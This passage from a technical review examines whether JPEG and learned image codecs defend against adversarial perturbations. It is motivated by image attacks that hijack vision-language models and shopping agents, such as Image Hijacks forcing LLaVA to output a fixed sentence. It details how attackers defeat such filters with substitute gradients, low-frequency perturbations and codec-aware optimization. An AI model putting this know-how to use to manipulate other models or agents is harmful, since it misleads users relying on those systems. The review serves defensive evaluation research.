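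If an attack works better with a substitute gradient than with the direct one, the direct gradient was misleading. The table above shows a mild case of this for JPEG. The effect was much larger for Hyperprior, a neural-network codec, whose accuracy was 78.7% against attacks using direct gradients and 0.02% against attacks using a substitute.

A transferred attack, which uses a perturbation computed on some other model, should normally do less damage than one computed on the defended system itself. Thermometer encoding, a defense that rounds each color value to a limited number of levels, showed the opposite. Combined with training on attacked images, it kept 80% accuracy against its designers' direct attack but only 67% against perturbations made for a different model. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

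Deliberately breaking the gradient does not help either. In k-Winners-Take-All, another defense in the 2020 study, each layer keeps only its largest values, so the output jumps abruptly with tiny changes to the input. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many nearby points, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. Under this attack, accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to zero, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version also trained on attacked images.

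A defense that passes all these checks may still be weak, because failed attacks don't rule out a successful one, and one would be enough to refute a claim of robustness.

### Why a standard adaptive test is not enough

By 2020 most designers knew to test their defenses against informed attackers, and nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied came with some adaptive evaluation. The researchers still circumvented every one, using only well-known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense requires its own analysis.

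An adaptive attack that barely outperforms an unaware one may be too weak to test the defense. A defense that blends each input with other images had a reported accuracy of 63% against unaware attackers and about 57% against informed ones. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defense.

Another of the thirteen defenses resembles JPEG. It keeps only an image's largest DCT coefficients, rebuilds the picture from them and passes it to a classifier trained on such pictures. Its designers tested it on handwritten digits, using attacks that could change a few pixels by any amount but were computed on the undefended classifier. They claimed over 75% accuracy when 55 pixels changed. Tramèr and colleagues computed attacks through the compression and needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels,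 compared with 15 for a classifier with no defense. Without a rounding step to block the gradient, the filter's compression added no measurable protection.

Evaluation has become harder as researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models. With a classifier, they can define success as a wrong label, limit the attacker to a fixed budget and count errors on a test set. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why this approach doesn't carry over easily. Language models answer in free text, so someone must judge whether an attack succeeded. Researchers often leave that to another language model, which makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. Companies update closed models without notice and surround them with filters that outsiders cannot inspect, so a tester whose altered image fails may not know whether the model resisted it or a hidden compression step removed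 the alteration. The harm a filter does is also harder to measure, because people use these models for an open-ended range of tasks.

Rando and colleagues add that text is hard to search with gradients because it consists of separate symbols, and that people still find stronger text attacks than software does. Images largely lack this obstacle to gradient search. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (*Image Hijacks*, 2023) tried to make LLaVA, an open VLM, output one exact sentence whatever the user asked. A leading automated text attack succeeded 13.5% of the time, while an image perturbed within 8/255 succeeded 99% of the time. An agent's actions are also easier to score than its prose, because a tester can check which product it bought or whether it sent an email.

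### Would severe compression solve the problem?

In an online discussion of *Image Hijacks*, one reader suggested that compressing every image very heavily before a model sees it might be a sufficient defense. The reader argued mainly that the model would lose little usefulness. People with very poor eyesight can talk about their surroundings without anyone noticing their impairment, and a chatbot asked to suggest landscaping products could probably answer almost as well from a 1-kilobyte photo of a garden as from a 500-kilobyte one. The reader was willing to bet about $2,000 that a mix of compression methods and several models could keep robust accuracy above 50% after another year of attacks.

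One person replied that Athalye and colleagues had already broken JPEG and similar defenses, and that researchers would know by now if compression were enough. One of the *Image Hijacks* researchers thought compression might stop faint perturbations, but possibly not visible patches, and expected attackers to adapt in any case. The same researcher noted that LLaVA already accepted only images of about 200 by 200 pixels.

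The reply is persuasive about ordinary JPEG but less so about severe compression, which the earlier attacks had mostly not tested. The 45% robust accuracy at quality 10 in *Feature Distillation* is close to the reader's threshold. But that attack assumed that the codec changes nothing, which becomes less accurate as compression gets harsher, so a better approximation of the codec would probably lower the figure. The reader also had a point about lost accuracy. A loss of 17 points is serious for a classifier that must tell 1,000 classes apart, but a chatbot often needs only the gist of a photo. An agent that has to read small text on a screen needs more detail.

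Combining several compression methods is unlikely to change much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three defenses, each built from several components, and concluded that ensembles of weak defenses are not strong.

Experiments on VLMs support the prediction about patches. Bailey and colleagues trained square patches to work anywhere in an image, and these still controlled LLaVA under heavy JPEG compression, even though the training had not included any. The patches were easy to see, since one had to cover about half the image to produce the exact sentence reliably, and some contained recognizable text and objects.

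*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) reports a similar contrast for MiniGPT-4, another open VLM. The attacker wanted the model to describe pictures in a positive tone, which it did for 18% of clean images. A perturbation spread across the whole picture raised this to 44%, and JPEG reduced it to 23%. With a visible patch, the rate was 54% without JPEG and 52% with it. Patches survived less well in *DRIFT* (2026), where JPEG at quality 50 cut the success of a patch attack on a robot-control model to 2%, and including JPEG in the attack's optimization raised it only to 28.7%.

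Faint perturbations can survive mild compression. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested a single perturbation designed to work on many different images. After JPEG compression at quality 90, it still succeeded in 88.9% of captioning tests on the model InstructBLIP. But quality 90 leaves most of an image intact, so this result is weak evidence about the reader's proposal. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* leaves a harder case as an open challenge for VLMs: a perturbation that people would not notice, built to survive heavy compression.

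JPEG's arithmetic does not rule out such an attack. At quality 10, JPEG rounds the coefficient for a block's average brightness to a multiple of 80, which equals 10 brightness levels. This coefficient is never more than 40 from a rounding boundary, and shifting the whole block by 5 levels moves it by 40. An attacker who knows the codec can therefore change almost any block by about 5 levels and make it come out 10 levels brighter or darker than it otherwise would. Severe compression leaves fewer patterns an attacker can use, but it can double the strength of a change that survives.

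## Why attacks move into low frequencies

Changes to a block's average brightness can survive even severe compression, so attackers can build the whole perturbation from low-frequency patterns. These change little from one pixel to the next, and codecs are designed to keep them.

### What counts as low frequency

JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8×8 pixels, but the transform also works on a whole image. For an image of d by d pixels, the DCT produces d by d coefficients in each color channel. Wave number j completes j half-cycles across a row, so its frequency is j/(2d) cycles per pixel.

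Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, define a low-frequency perturbation with a ratio r between 0 and 1. (Guo had also led the 2017 comparison of JPEG with other image treatments.) The attacker may use only the lowest r·d by r·d coefficients, and all others stay at zero. The fastest remaining wave has a frequency of about

r·d / (2d) = r/2 cycles per pixel

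whatever the size of the image. With r = 1/8, the cutoff is 1/16 cycle per pixel, or one full wave every 16 pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, this leaves 28 by 28 coefficients in each of three color channels. The attacker therefore controls 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528.

The same frequency appears inside JPEG, where the first pattern after the constant one in an 8×8 block completes half a wave across eight pixels, or one wave every 16 pixels. Waves in an image rarely line up with the blocks, but a horizontal or vertical wave at the cutoff always puts over 99% of its energy into the three broadest patterns in its direction. JPEG records these patterns finely. At quality 50, their steps in the brightness table are between 10 and 16, while the largest step in the table is 121.

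If a horizontal wave at the cutoff raises and lowers brightness by up to 2 levels and lines up with the blocks, it changes one coefficient in each block by 11.3. The step for that coefficient is 11, so the rounded value moves by at least one step whatever the picture contains. At the same quality, JPEG erased a ±2-level checkerboard from a smooth block. The match is looser for color because chroma subsampling stores the same wave in half as many values and the color steps are coarser.

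*MetaCloak-JPEG* found that at JPEG quality 50, at least 95% of the energy in the lowest frequency bands survived, compared with 56.5% in the high band. It also reports that perturbations move into low and middle frequencies when the search for them accounts for JPEG. Its tests covered only four face photos.

### Attacks restricted to slow waves

Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested whether attacks were still possible after giving up 63 of every 64 coefficients. They attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos with full access to its gradients, using a method that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. They measured the size of each change by the mean squared error, the average squared change in a color value on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column converts it to levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

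| Coefficients available | Attack success | Mean squared error | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 | 1.3 levels |
| 2,352 (r = 1/8) | 100% | 0.000069 | 2.1 levels |
| 588 (r = 1/16) | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 3.2 levels |
| 147 (r = 1/32) | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 3.2 levels |

At r = 1/8, the attack still succeeded on every image, with about 2.5 times the mean squared error. The typical change in levels grew by a factor of only 1.6. The success rate began to fall when the attacker had a few hundred coefficients or fewer.

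Low frequencies are even more useful to an attacker who cannot compute gradients and has to guess. Random noise limited to low frequencies fooled the network more often than noise of the same size spread over all frequencies, and the best cutoff was again around r = 1/8. The researchers then modified the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's final answer, to use low-frequency steps. The attack starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the answer wrong. To reach a mean squared error of 0.001, a typical change of about 8 levels, it needed a median of 4,020 queries with steps over all frequencies and 1,128 with low-frequency steps.

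In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) found a similar advantage with a different kind of smooth noise, taken from computer graphics. Their attack had to make the model give one particular wrong answer, which is much harder than causing just any error. The smooth noise raised the boundary attack's success rate within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also placed one of two filters in front of the network: JPEG compression at quality 75, or a reduction of each color value to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either filter. The low-frequency version brought the average error down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without needing information about which filter was in place.

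However, the attack got feedback from the complete system, because every query went through the filter before reaching the network. An attacker who can submit only one image would not get this feedback. The filters also increased the number of queries the attack needed. Without them, it needed only 1,128 queries on half of the images to reach the same error.

The ordinary attack probably failed against JPEG because many of its small random changes lay in fine patterns, which JPEG's quantization table rounds away. The attacker therefore learned little from the answers about which direction to take. Reducing the color values to 3 bits doesn't preserve low frequencies in the same way, because it rounds each value separately. But a low-frequency wave pushes many neighboring values in the same direction, so the average over the area still shifts after rounding.

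### Slower waves or a smaller search?

In these experiments, the attacker used lower frequencies but also searched among far fewer possibilities, which alone might have sped up the search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two effects by comparing four masks. Each mask kept the same number of coefficients from a 299×299 image, taken from the lowest frequencies, the middle ones, the highest ones or a random selection. The low-frequency mask always produced the strongest attack, so a smaller search alone does not explain the advantage.

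Their main low-frequency mask kept 128 by 128 coefficients, or 18.3% of the total. Its cutoff is about one wave every 4.7 pixels, so "low" includes a much wider range of frequencies here than in the work of Guo, Frank and Weinberger. In a JPEG block, the mask covers roughly the four lowest frequencies in each direction, where the quantization steps for brightness reach 29 at quality 50.

The targets came from a 2017 competition held by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each of the four best defenses placed a preprocessor in front of a group of classifiers that included the same strong network. That network had undergone adversarial training, meaning that its developers had trained it on attacked images. Sharma and colleagues combined each preprocessor with this network alone:

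- The winning defense used a neural network trained to remove perturbations.
- The second resized each image at random and added random padding.
- The third sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated the image.
- The fourth replaced each pixel with the median of its neighborhood.

The attacker computed perturbations on the adversarially trained network without its preprocessor. The preprocessors added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. The attack succeeded equally often with and without the winning denoiser, even when the attacker required one particular wrong answer out of 1,000. Low-frequency perturbations computed on other models also transferred to the defended systems much better than unrestricted ones, but not when the attacker required a particular wrong answer.

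This is indirect evidence about codecs because none of the four preprocessors was JPEG. Median smoothing is the most similar to JPEG, since it also removes fine variation and mostly preserves slow changes. Random resizing and rotation do not target any frequency band, but a small shift or a slight change of size alters a pixel-level pattern much more than a slow wave.

On undefended networks, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one and did not transfer better from one network to another. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency perturbations have no general advantage. They work well against defended networks because the defenses reduced vulnerability mainly at other frequencies, leaving these networks about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

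### Would people see the waves that survive?

The same study found that at 16/255, the competition's budget, low-frequency perturbations were visible when the attacker kept 128 by 128 coefficients or fewer, while unrestricted perturbations remained hard to see. People would still describe the picture the same way despite the visible waves, for example as a standing woman.

These results can count for or against using a codec as a filter. The codec fails to stop the attack, because the perturbation survives and the model gives the wrong answer. But if only low-frequency perturbations survive, and people see those more easily, the codec may force attackers to choose between a weaker attack and a visible one. Sharma and colleagues are hopeful, suggesting that a model relying on low frequencies might resist imperceptible perturbations without any adversarial training.

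JPEG's table offers some support for this, because its steps come from visibility tests. The wave of 2 levels in the example above just exceeds its step. A wave strong enough to change the rounded value in every block was therefore also about strong enough for viewers in those tests to see. The images that Guo, Frank and Weinberger produced against defended networks fit this too. They counted a mean squared error of 0.001 as imperceptible, but point out patches of color in their examples.

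However, signals that survive compression are not always visible, because weaker waves partly survive and texture can hide stronger ones. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on ImageNet photos, apparently contradicting Sharma and colleagues. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the perturbation budget, which was mainly 4/255 in the Maiya study and 16/255 in the Sharma study. Both studies judged visibility from example images, so neither shows how often an ordinary viewer would notice the perturbations.

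Human contrast sensitivity also falls at very low frequencies, which leaves a further gap. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, put its peak at 4 to 6 cycles per degree and assume a display with 64 pixels per degree. On that display, the r = 1/8 cutoff of 1/16 cycle per pixel equals 4 cycles per degree. An attacker limited to r = 1/8 can therefore use frequencies from the most visible down to those of gradual changes across the image, which people see poorly but JPEG preserves.

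An attacker who wanted to stay well below the peak might use only waves under 1 cycle per degree, or 1/64 cycle per pixel. In a 224-pixel image, this corresponds to r = 1/32 and leaves 147 coefficients, with which the attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on 56% of images. The number of coefficients below this frequency grows with the area of the image. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,072, more than the 2,352 that were enough for complete success at the smaller size. The product tile in the mock webshop, at 157 by 220 pixels, has only about 100. This number is a rough guide to an attacker's chances, which also depend heavily on the model, but it suggests that nearly invisible slow waves are more dangerous in large images than in thumbnails.

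It is less clear how strongly VLMs respond to such waves. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed open models patches of random noise limited to one frequency band and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They raised the contrast until the models answered yes half the time. Most models needed more contrast than people do at low frequencies, while some needed less at high frequencies. This favors a codec, because the codec would remove the high-frequency signals that some models detect more easily than people do and leave the low-frequency signals that people detect before most models.

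But the test measures what a model reports about random noise, and an attacker can design a pattern with the same contrast that has a much greater effect. The results also varied with the wording of the question and between closely related models. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL model's sensitivity curve had a correlation of 0.86 with the human curve, while the larger model's had only 0.31.

Attackers who care most about staying unseen often avoid low frequencies. *DASH* (2025) describes one attack that penalizes low-frequency changes and another that removes fine detail people cannot perceive, rather than adding anything. The first should be easier for a codec to erase, but compression cannot undo the second because it cannot restore missing detail.

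Even a visible low-frequency change may not alert anyone. A faint cloudy pattern on a product photo can pass for poor lighting or a cheap camera, and when an agent shops unattended, nobody may look at the photo at all. A codec that pushes attackers towards visible changes helps only if a person or another check looks for them.

### Adversarial signals have no fixed band

The frequencies that adversarial perturbations occupy depend on how the network was trained. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) computed perturbations against several networks and measured how the energy was distributed. For a network with ordinary training, it was spread evenly over the spectrum, which makes the perturbations high-frequency only in comparison with natural photos. After adversarial training, perturbations concentrated in low frequencies.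 Early results with JPEG had suggested that adversarial signals were mostly high-frequency noise, and the success of low-frequency attacks could suggest that models are especially weak at low frequencies, but the study found that neither holds in general.

Yin and colleagues also added waves of a single frequency to images. The ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the very lowest frequencies, so they expected an attacker who searched among low frequencies to find errors easily. They therefore argue that methods that remove high frequencies, including JPEG, should not withstand the worst perturbations. Some strong single waves reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 10%, though people could still recognize the images.

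Models can also use information in both low and high frequencies that people cannot. Networks trained and tested on heavily blurred ImageNet pictures classified over 30% correctly, even when the pictures looked like simple blobs of color. With the low frequencies removed instead, networks reached 50% using nearly invisible detail. The blurred pictures are a particular problem for the idea of a perceptual filter because they show that low frequencies also contain information that models use better than people do.

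Making a model depend more on low frequencies can also reduce its accuracy on some images. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with a filter that removed high frequencies from every image. Accuracy on images with random noise rose from 44.9% to 49.0%, but fell from 57.2% to 40.3% on images with artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2% to 70.8%. A model retrained to work behind a strong codec might show the same weakness, though the codec would not remove exactly the same detail.

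The advantage of low frequencies also depends on the type of picture. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. The attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all frequencies, 46.4% when limited to the lowest 16 by 16 coefficients and 26.5% when limited to the lowest 4 by 4. The target was an adversarially trained network, the kind against which low-frequency attacks had worked well on larger photos. Sharma and colleagues think this happened because CIFAR-10 pictures are too small to contain a varied range of frequencies.

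Maiya and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the dataset's content. They measured which perturbation frequencies most influenced a network's output. For CIFAR-10, these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For ImageNet, they were in the low and middle range even before adversarial training. The researchers also retrained the networks on shrunken ImageNet images and concluded that image size was not the main cause.

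Their account is supported by a second experiment, in which they deleted 90% of the information in the lowest quarter of frequencies during training. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 but by about 35 points on ImageNet, so networks trained on ImageNet depend far more on that band. This helps explain why low-frequency attacks work so well on ordinary photographs, and why results on tiny pictures like those in CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to how much a codec will help an agent.

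*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) reports that training networks to use only certain frequencies could lead to robust accuracies up to 41 points apart on different datasets, even when the restriction was the same. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports that which frequencies matter also depends on the training method and the network's design. A defender therefore cannot choose a safe cutoff from general principles and has to measure the particular model.

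For VLMs, the most direct evidence comes from Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*. They tested five models from the Qwen and BLIP families with a gradient-free search that tried random changes within one frequency band and kept those that changed the answer most. Changes in a narrow middle band altered image captions, and changes in a high band shifted the models' ratings of whether a picture was real.

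Most effects were modest. On a ten-point scale, one Qwen model's average rating for real photos fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the collection. The larger BLIP model was much less stable. On one set of real photos, its average rating fell from 5.8 to 1.7, and the share it judged real fell from 78% to 23%. The search tried at most 100 candidates per image, so a stronger attack would probably do more damage.

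High-frequency changes also altered captions, though less than middle-frequency ones did. Vice and colleagues left out low frequencies because changes there were visible, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues. We therefore don't know from their study how sensitive these models are to changes in the range that codecs preserve best. They also did not test compression, but JPEG would probably remove much of the high-band signal and less of the middle-band one.

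Attackers can also use more than one frequency band. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) shows that perturbations meant to protect images by stopping image generators from learning a subject still tend towards high frequencies. JPEG compression at quality 25 turned these patterns into something close to random error.

*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads its perturbations over all frequencies. Classifiers trained on the protected images stayed close to random guessing even after JPEG compression at a wide range of quality settings combined with a filter that removed high frequencies. The effect on CLIP was much smaller, with accuracy falling by about 4% without the filter and 6% with it. These results show that part of a broad signal can be enough to disrupt training, and that this part remains after a codec removes most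 of the spectrum. However, a model in training can absorb the same weak signal from thousands of images, so whether a single picture could steer an agent this way remains untested here.

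## Learned codecs and the effect of realistic reconstruction

JPEG's wave patterns and step sizes are fixed and public, so an attacker can work out in advance which changes will survive compression. In a learned codec, neural networks trained on photographs replace these patterns and step sizes, and the training determines what the codec keeps and how it rebuilds the rest. Images compressed this way often look better than JPEGs at much smaller file sizes, which made learned codecs an obvious candidate for a stronger filter.

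### From encoder to decoder

*Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (Chen and Ma, 2021) describes the usual design of a learned codec. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of numbers called the latent code. It typically halves the width and height four times, so each grid position stands for 16×16 pixels, and a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid. With 192 numbers per position, a common choice, the code has 37,632 numbers, a quarter of the image's 150,528 color values.

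The codec then rounds every number in the latent code, which can erase a perturbation, as in JPEG. But a JPEG coefficient measures one known pattern in one block, while a number in the latent code depends on a wider area of the image in a complicated way, so no table shows how large a perturbation must be to change the rounded number.

Next, an entropy model estimates how likely each rounded number is, and a lossless coder uses these estimates to pack the numbers into a file. A number with estimated probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 0.01 bits if p is 99% and 10 bits if p is 0.1%. At 0.15 bits per pixel, the 224×224-pixel image gets about 7,500 bits, or 0.2 bits per number, so most of the numbers have to be highly predictable.

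Finally, a decoder network turns the rounded code back into an image. Its layers roughly mirror the encoder's, but training sets their weights separately. Unlike JPEG's transform and its inverse, the two networks therefore generally would not return the original image even without rounding.

An operator who uses the codec only as a filter doesn't need to store or send a compressed file, so the rounded code can go straight to the decoder. The entropy model still affects the result because it determines how heavily the codec is penalized during training for keeping each piece of information.

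### Distortion and realism

Training adjusts the networks to minimize a single number, the loss. Räber and colleagues, in *Keep It Real*, write it as:

loss = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the estimated number of bits. Distortion is the average difference between each decompressed image and its own original, for example the squared error. Realism compares whole collections of images instead:

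realism = −d(decompressed images, natural images)

Here d measures how much the statistics of the two collections differ, so realism is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The weights λ and β set how much each goal counts. Because d is hard to compute, HiFiC was trained alongside a second network that learned to distinguish decompressed pictures from real ones, and the codec was rewarded when that network failed.

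The two goals conflict when the code contains too little information to recover the original. Suppose the code identifies an area as foliage, but a certain pixel is equally likely to have a brightness of 100 or 140. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is 120, which is always off by 20, for an average squared error of 400. If the decoder does this everywhere, the foliage blurs. A decoder that outputs 100 half the time and 140 half the time produces natural-looking leaves, but it is off by 40 half the time, so its average squared error is 800. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved in 2018 that codecs cannot avoid this tradeoff.

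Hyperprior (2018) and ELIC (2022) are learned codecs that minimize distortion. HiFiC (2020) aims for realism and fills in plausible texture where the original is lost. MRIC (2023) and CRDR (2024) let the user choose how realistic the output should be, so researchers can vary realism with the same trained network.

Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realistic reconstruction might protect a classifier. Classifiers make more mistakes on blurred or blocky pictures, which differ from the photographs they trained on, and invented texture may cover what remains of a perturbation. The second reason has a weakness because these codecs are deterministic. The same input always produces the same texture, and an attacker who can compute gradients through the codec can influence that texture.

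### The first comparison with JPEG

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber et al., April 2025) compared ELIC and HiFiC with JPEG at quality 25 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table shows the accuracy, at a budget of 8/255, of a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Codec | Bits per pixel | No attack | Attack ignores the codec | Attack goes through the codec |
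|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.78 | 100% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 99% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 100% | 98% | 8% |

Without a codec, the attack reduced accuracy to 1%. When the attacker did not know about the codec, the learned codecs stopped almost all attacks, while JPEG stopped only about half. An attacker who used the codec's gradients defeated all three codecs, reducing accuracy to 4–20% on a ten-class test where random guessing scores about 10%. The paper's abstract describes the remaining protection as substantial, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

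The comparison also puts JPEG at a disadvantage, because JPEG kept more than five times as many bits per pixel as the other codecs. At the similar bitrates reported in the paper's appendix, the learned codecs had no advantage over JPEG. Against the unaware attack, JPEG at quality 10 (0.48 bits per pixel) scored 92.5%, the middle setting of HiFiC (0.43) scored 92.1%, and ELIC (0.42) scored only 67.5%. All three fell to about 5% when the attack went through the codec.

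Bitrate may be the wrong thing to match, however, since a filter's operator cares more about accuracy on ordinary images than about file size. JPEG at quality 10 and the stronger settings of ELIC and HiFiC in the table all left clean accuracy between 99.2% and 99.5%. Among these settings, the learned codecs did better under the unaware attack, with 97% and 98% against JPEG's 92.5%. ELIC also did better than JPEG under the informed attack, with 20% against 5%. But Imagenette is so easy that codec damage barely lowers accuracy on it, so a harder test is needed to show how much these settings degrade ordinary images.

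The learned codecs were reasonably fast. On a single graphics card, classifying an image took 5 milliseconds without a codec, 8 with JPEG and 14 with ELIC or HiFiC.

### Stronger attacks on ImageNet

In *Keep It Real*, published in August 2025, Räber and colleagues repeated their evaluation with stronger attacks and the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-50 that received images after they had passed through each codec, and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. The table shows percent accuracy at 4/255. In the last column, the attacker replaced the codec's gradient with that of a network trained to imitate the codec.

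| Codec | No attack | Attack ignores the codec | Codec's own gradient | Substitute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior's high score in the fourth column comes from the gradient masking mentioned earlier. The substitute gradient cut its accuracy to 1.0%. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's own gradient with random numbers, accuracy after 400 attack steps was 79.2%, almost the same as with the real gradient.

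The other codecs' own gradients worked and gave stronger attacks than the substitute did. This is some evidence that a broken gradient alone does not explain these codecs' remaining accuracy.

Räber and colleagues treat Hyperprior and HiFiC as the low-realism and high-realism versions of one codec, and take the rise from 1.0% to 11.8% as evidence for realism. That comparison is weak because the two codecs also discard very different amounts of information. The classifier scored about 81% without a codec, and Hyperprior at this setting lowered that by only 2 points, while HiFiC lowered it by 19. HiFiC may therefore have done better because it removed more of the perturbation. ELIC, which was not trained for realism, also beat HiFiC at this budget, although HiFiC was slightly ahead at 8/255. Realism alone therefore does not predict which of two different codecs will protect better.

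CRDR and MRIC provide a better test because only the realism setting changed. Accuracy under attack rose in both. For MRIC, it rose from 26.7% to 39.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 52.8% to 63.1%. CRDR showed the same pattern with a vision transformer in place of ResNet-50.

### How much of the gain comes from higher clean accuracy?

Those attacks on the codecs' own gradients used only ten steps. For CRDR, Räber and colleagues also ran 400-step attacks on 5,000 images. The last two columns show accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images at the same realism setting.

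| Budget | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism | Share kept, low realism | Share kept, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2/255 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 42% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 17% | 31% |
| 8/255 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 16/255 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1% | 2% |

At 4/255, high realism raised accuracy under attack by 11.5 points, but it also raised clean accuracy by 15.9 points, which gave the classifier more correct answers to keep under attack. The low-realism setting kept 17% of its clean accuracy. If the high-realism setting had kept the same share, it would have scored 10.3% under attack. By this estimate, 2.6 of the 11.5 points come from higher clean accuracy and 8.9 from better resistance to the attack.

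The split depends on which factor changes first. If the share kept rises first, while clean accuracy is still at its lower value, resistance accounts for 6.6 points of the gain and clean accuracy for 4.9. In either order, resistance accounts for more than half of the gain.

Even that remainder may not come from realism as such. The classifier handles CRDR's low-realism pictures badly, and may classify many of them correctly by such a small margin that a small perturbation would change the answer. Retraining the classifier separately on the output of each setting would help to test this, much as Guo and colleagues retrained theirs on JPEG images. Räber and colleagues used standard classifiers without retraining them. An operator who cannot retrain the model benefits from the extra accuracy whatever its cause, but the result is weaker evidence that realistic pictures are inherently harder to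 attack.

In their other measurements, accuracy under attack rose steadily with realism for both adjustable codecs. Accuracy was highest at a moderate level of distortion, since too little preserves the perturbation and too much destroys the content. The best level of distortion was higher when realism was high, probably because a codec with realistic output can discard more of the image before the changes cause classification errors.

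### Checks for gradient masking

Realism could also have helped by making the attacker's gradient less useful. To check, Räber and colleagues plotted the classifier's error around attacked images, since a jagged error surface would mislead a gradient search. The standard deviation of the surface was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with CRDR at low realism and 0.316 with CRDR at high realism.

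Greater realism therefore did not make the surface rougher. But at both settings CRDR made it about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's, so the codec itself may still mask gradients, though the plots make masking a less likely explanation for the difference between the two settings.

Running the attack for more steps lowered accuracy substantially. At 4/255, accuracy with high realism was 36.1% after 10 steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100, 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400. Accuracy had nearly leveled off by then, so running the same attack for longer would probably gain little, though a different attack could still do better.

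In one variation, the attacker computed gradients with CRDR set to a lower realism and used them to attack the high-realism setting. At 8/255 with ten steps, this reduced accuracy to 21.2%, compared with 24.3% using gradients from the high-realism setting itself. At 16/255, gradients from the imitation network also worked better than CRDR's own, reducing accuracy to 8.0% rather than 13.9%. Both results suggest that the high-realism gradient is somewhat misleading, and that the reported accuracies are upper bounds on accuracy under attack.

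No independent group appears to have published a replication of the realism result or an attack that breaks it. The evidence comes from one team, which did not repeat its experiments with different random seeds and left out codecs based on diffusion models, the most realistic kind, because of the computation required.

### Why fifty rounds of JPEG did not help

In the April paper, Räber and colleagues had also claimed that compressing an image repeatedly protects a classifier better than compressing it once. They ran each image through JPEG several times before classifying it, and computed the attacker's gradient through every round. With ResNet-50 on Imagenette at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 21% after one round, 93% after five and 98% after ten, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

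The August paper withdrew this claim. On ImageNet, Räber and colleagues used 50 rounds of JPEG, which gave 69.9% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy was still 67.9% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but a simpler attack that used only one round reduced it to 7.1%, close to the 5.5% for images compressed once.

JPEG's rounding probably explains both results. After the first round, the coefficients already lie close to whole numbers of steps, so compressing again at the same quality removes hardly any more of the perturbation. But attackers need a gradient to find the perturbation, and they compute it by replacing rounding with a smooth function. That function is nearly flat close to whole numbers, so each further round multiplies the gradient by another small slope, until almost nothing is left.

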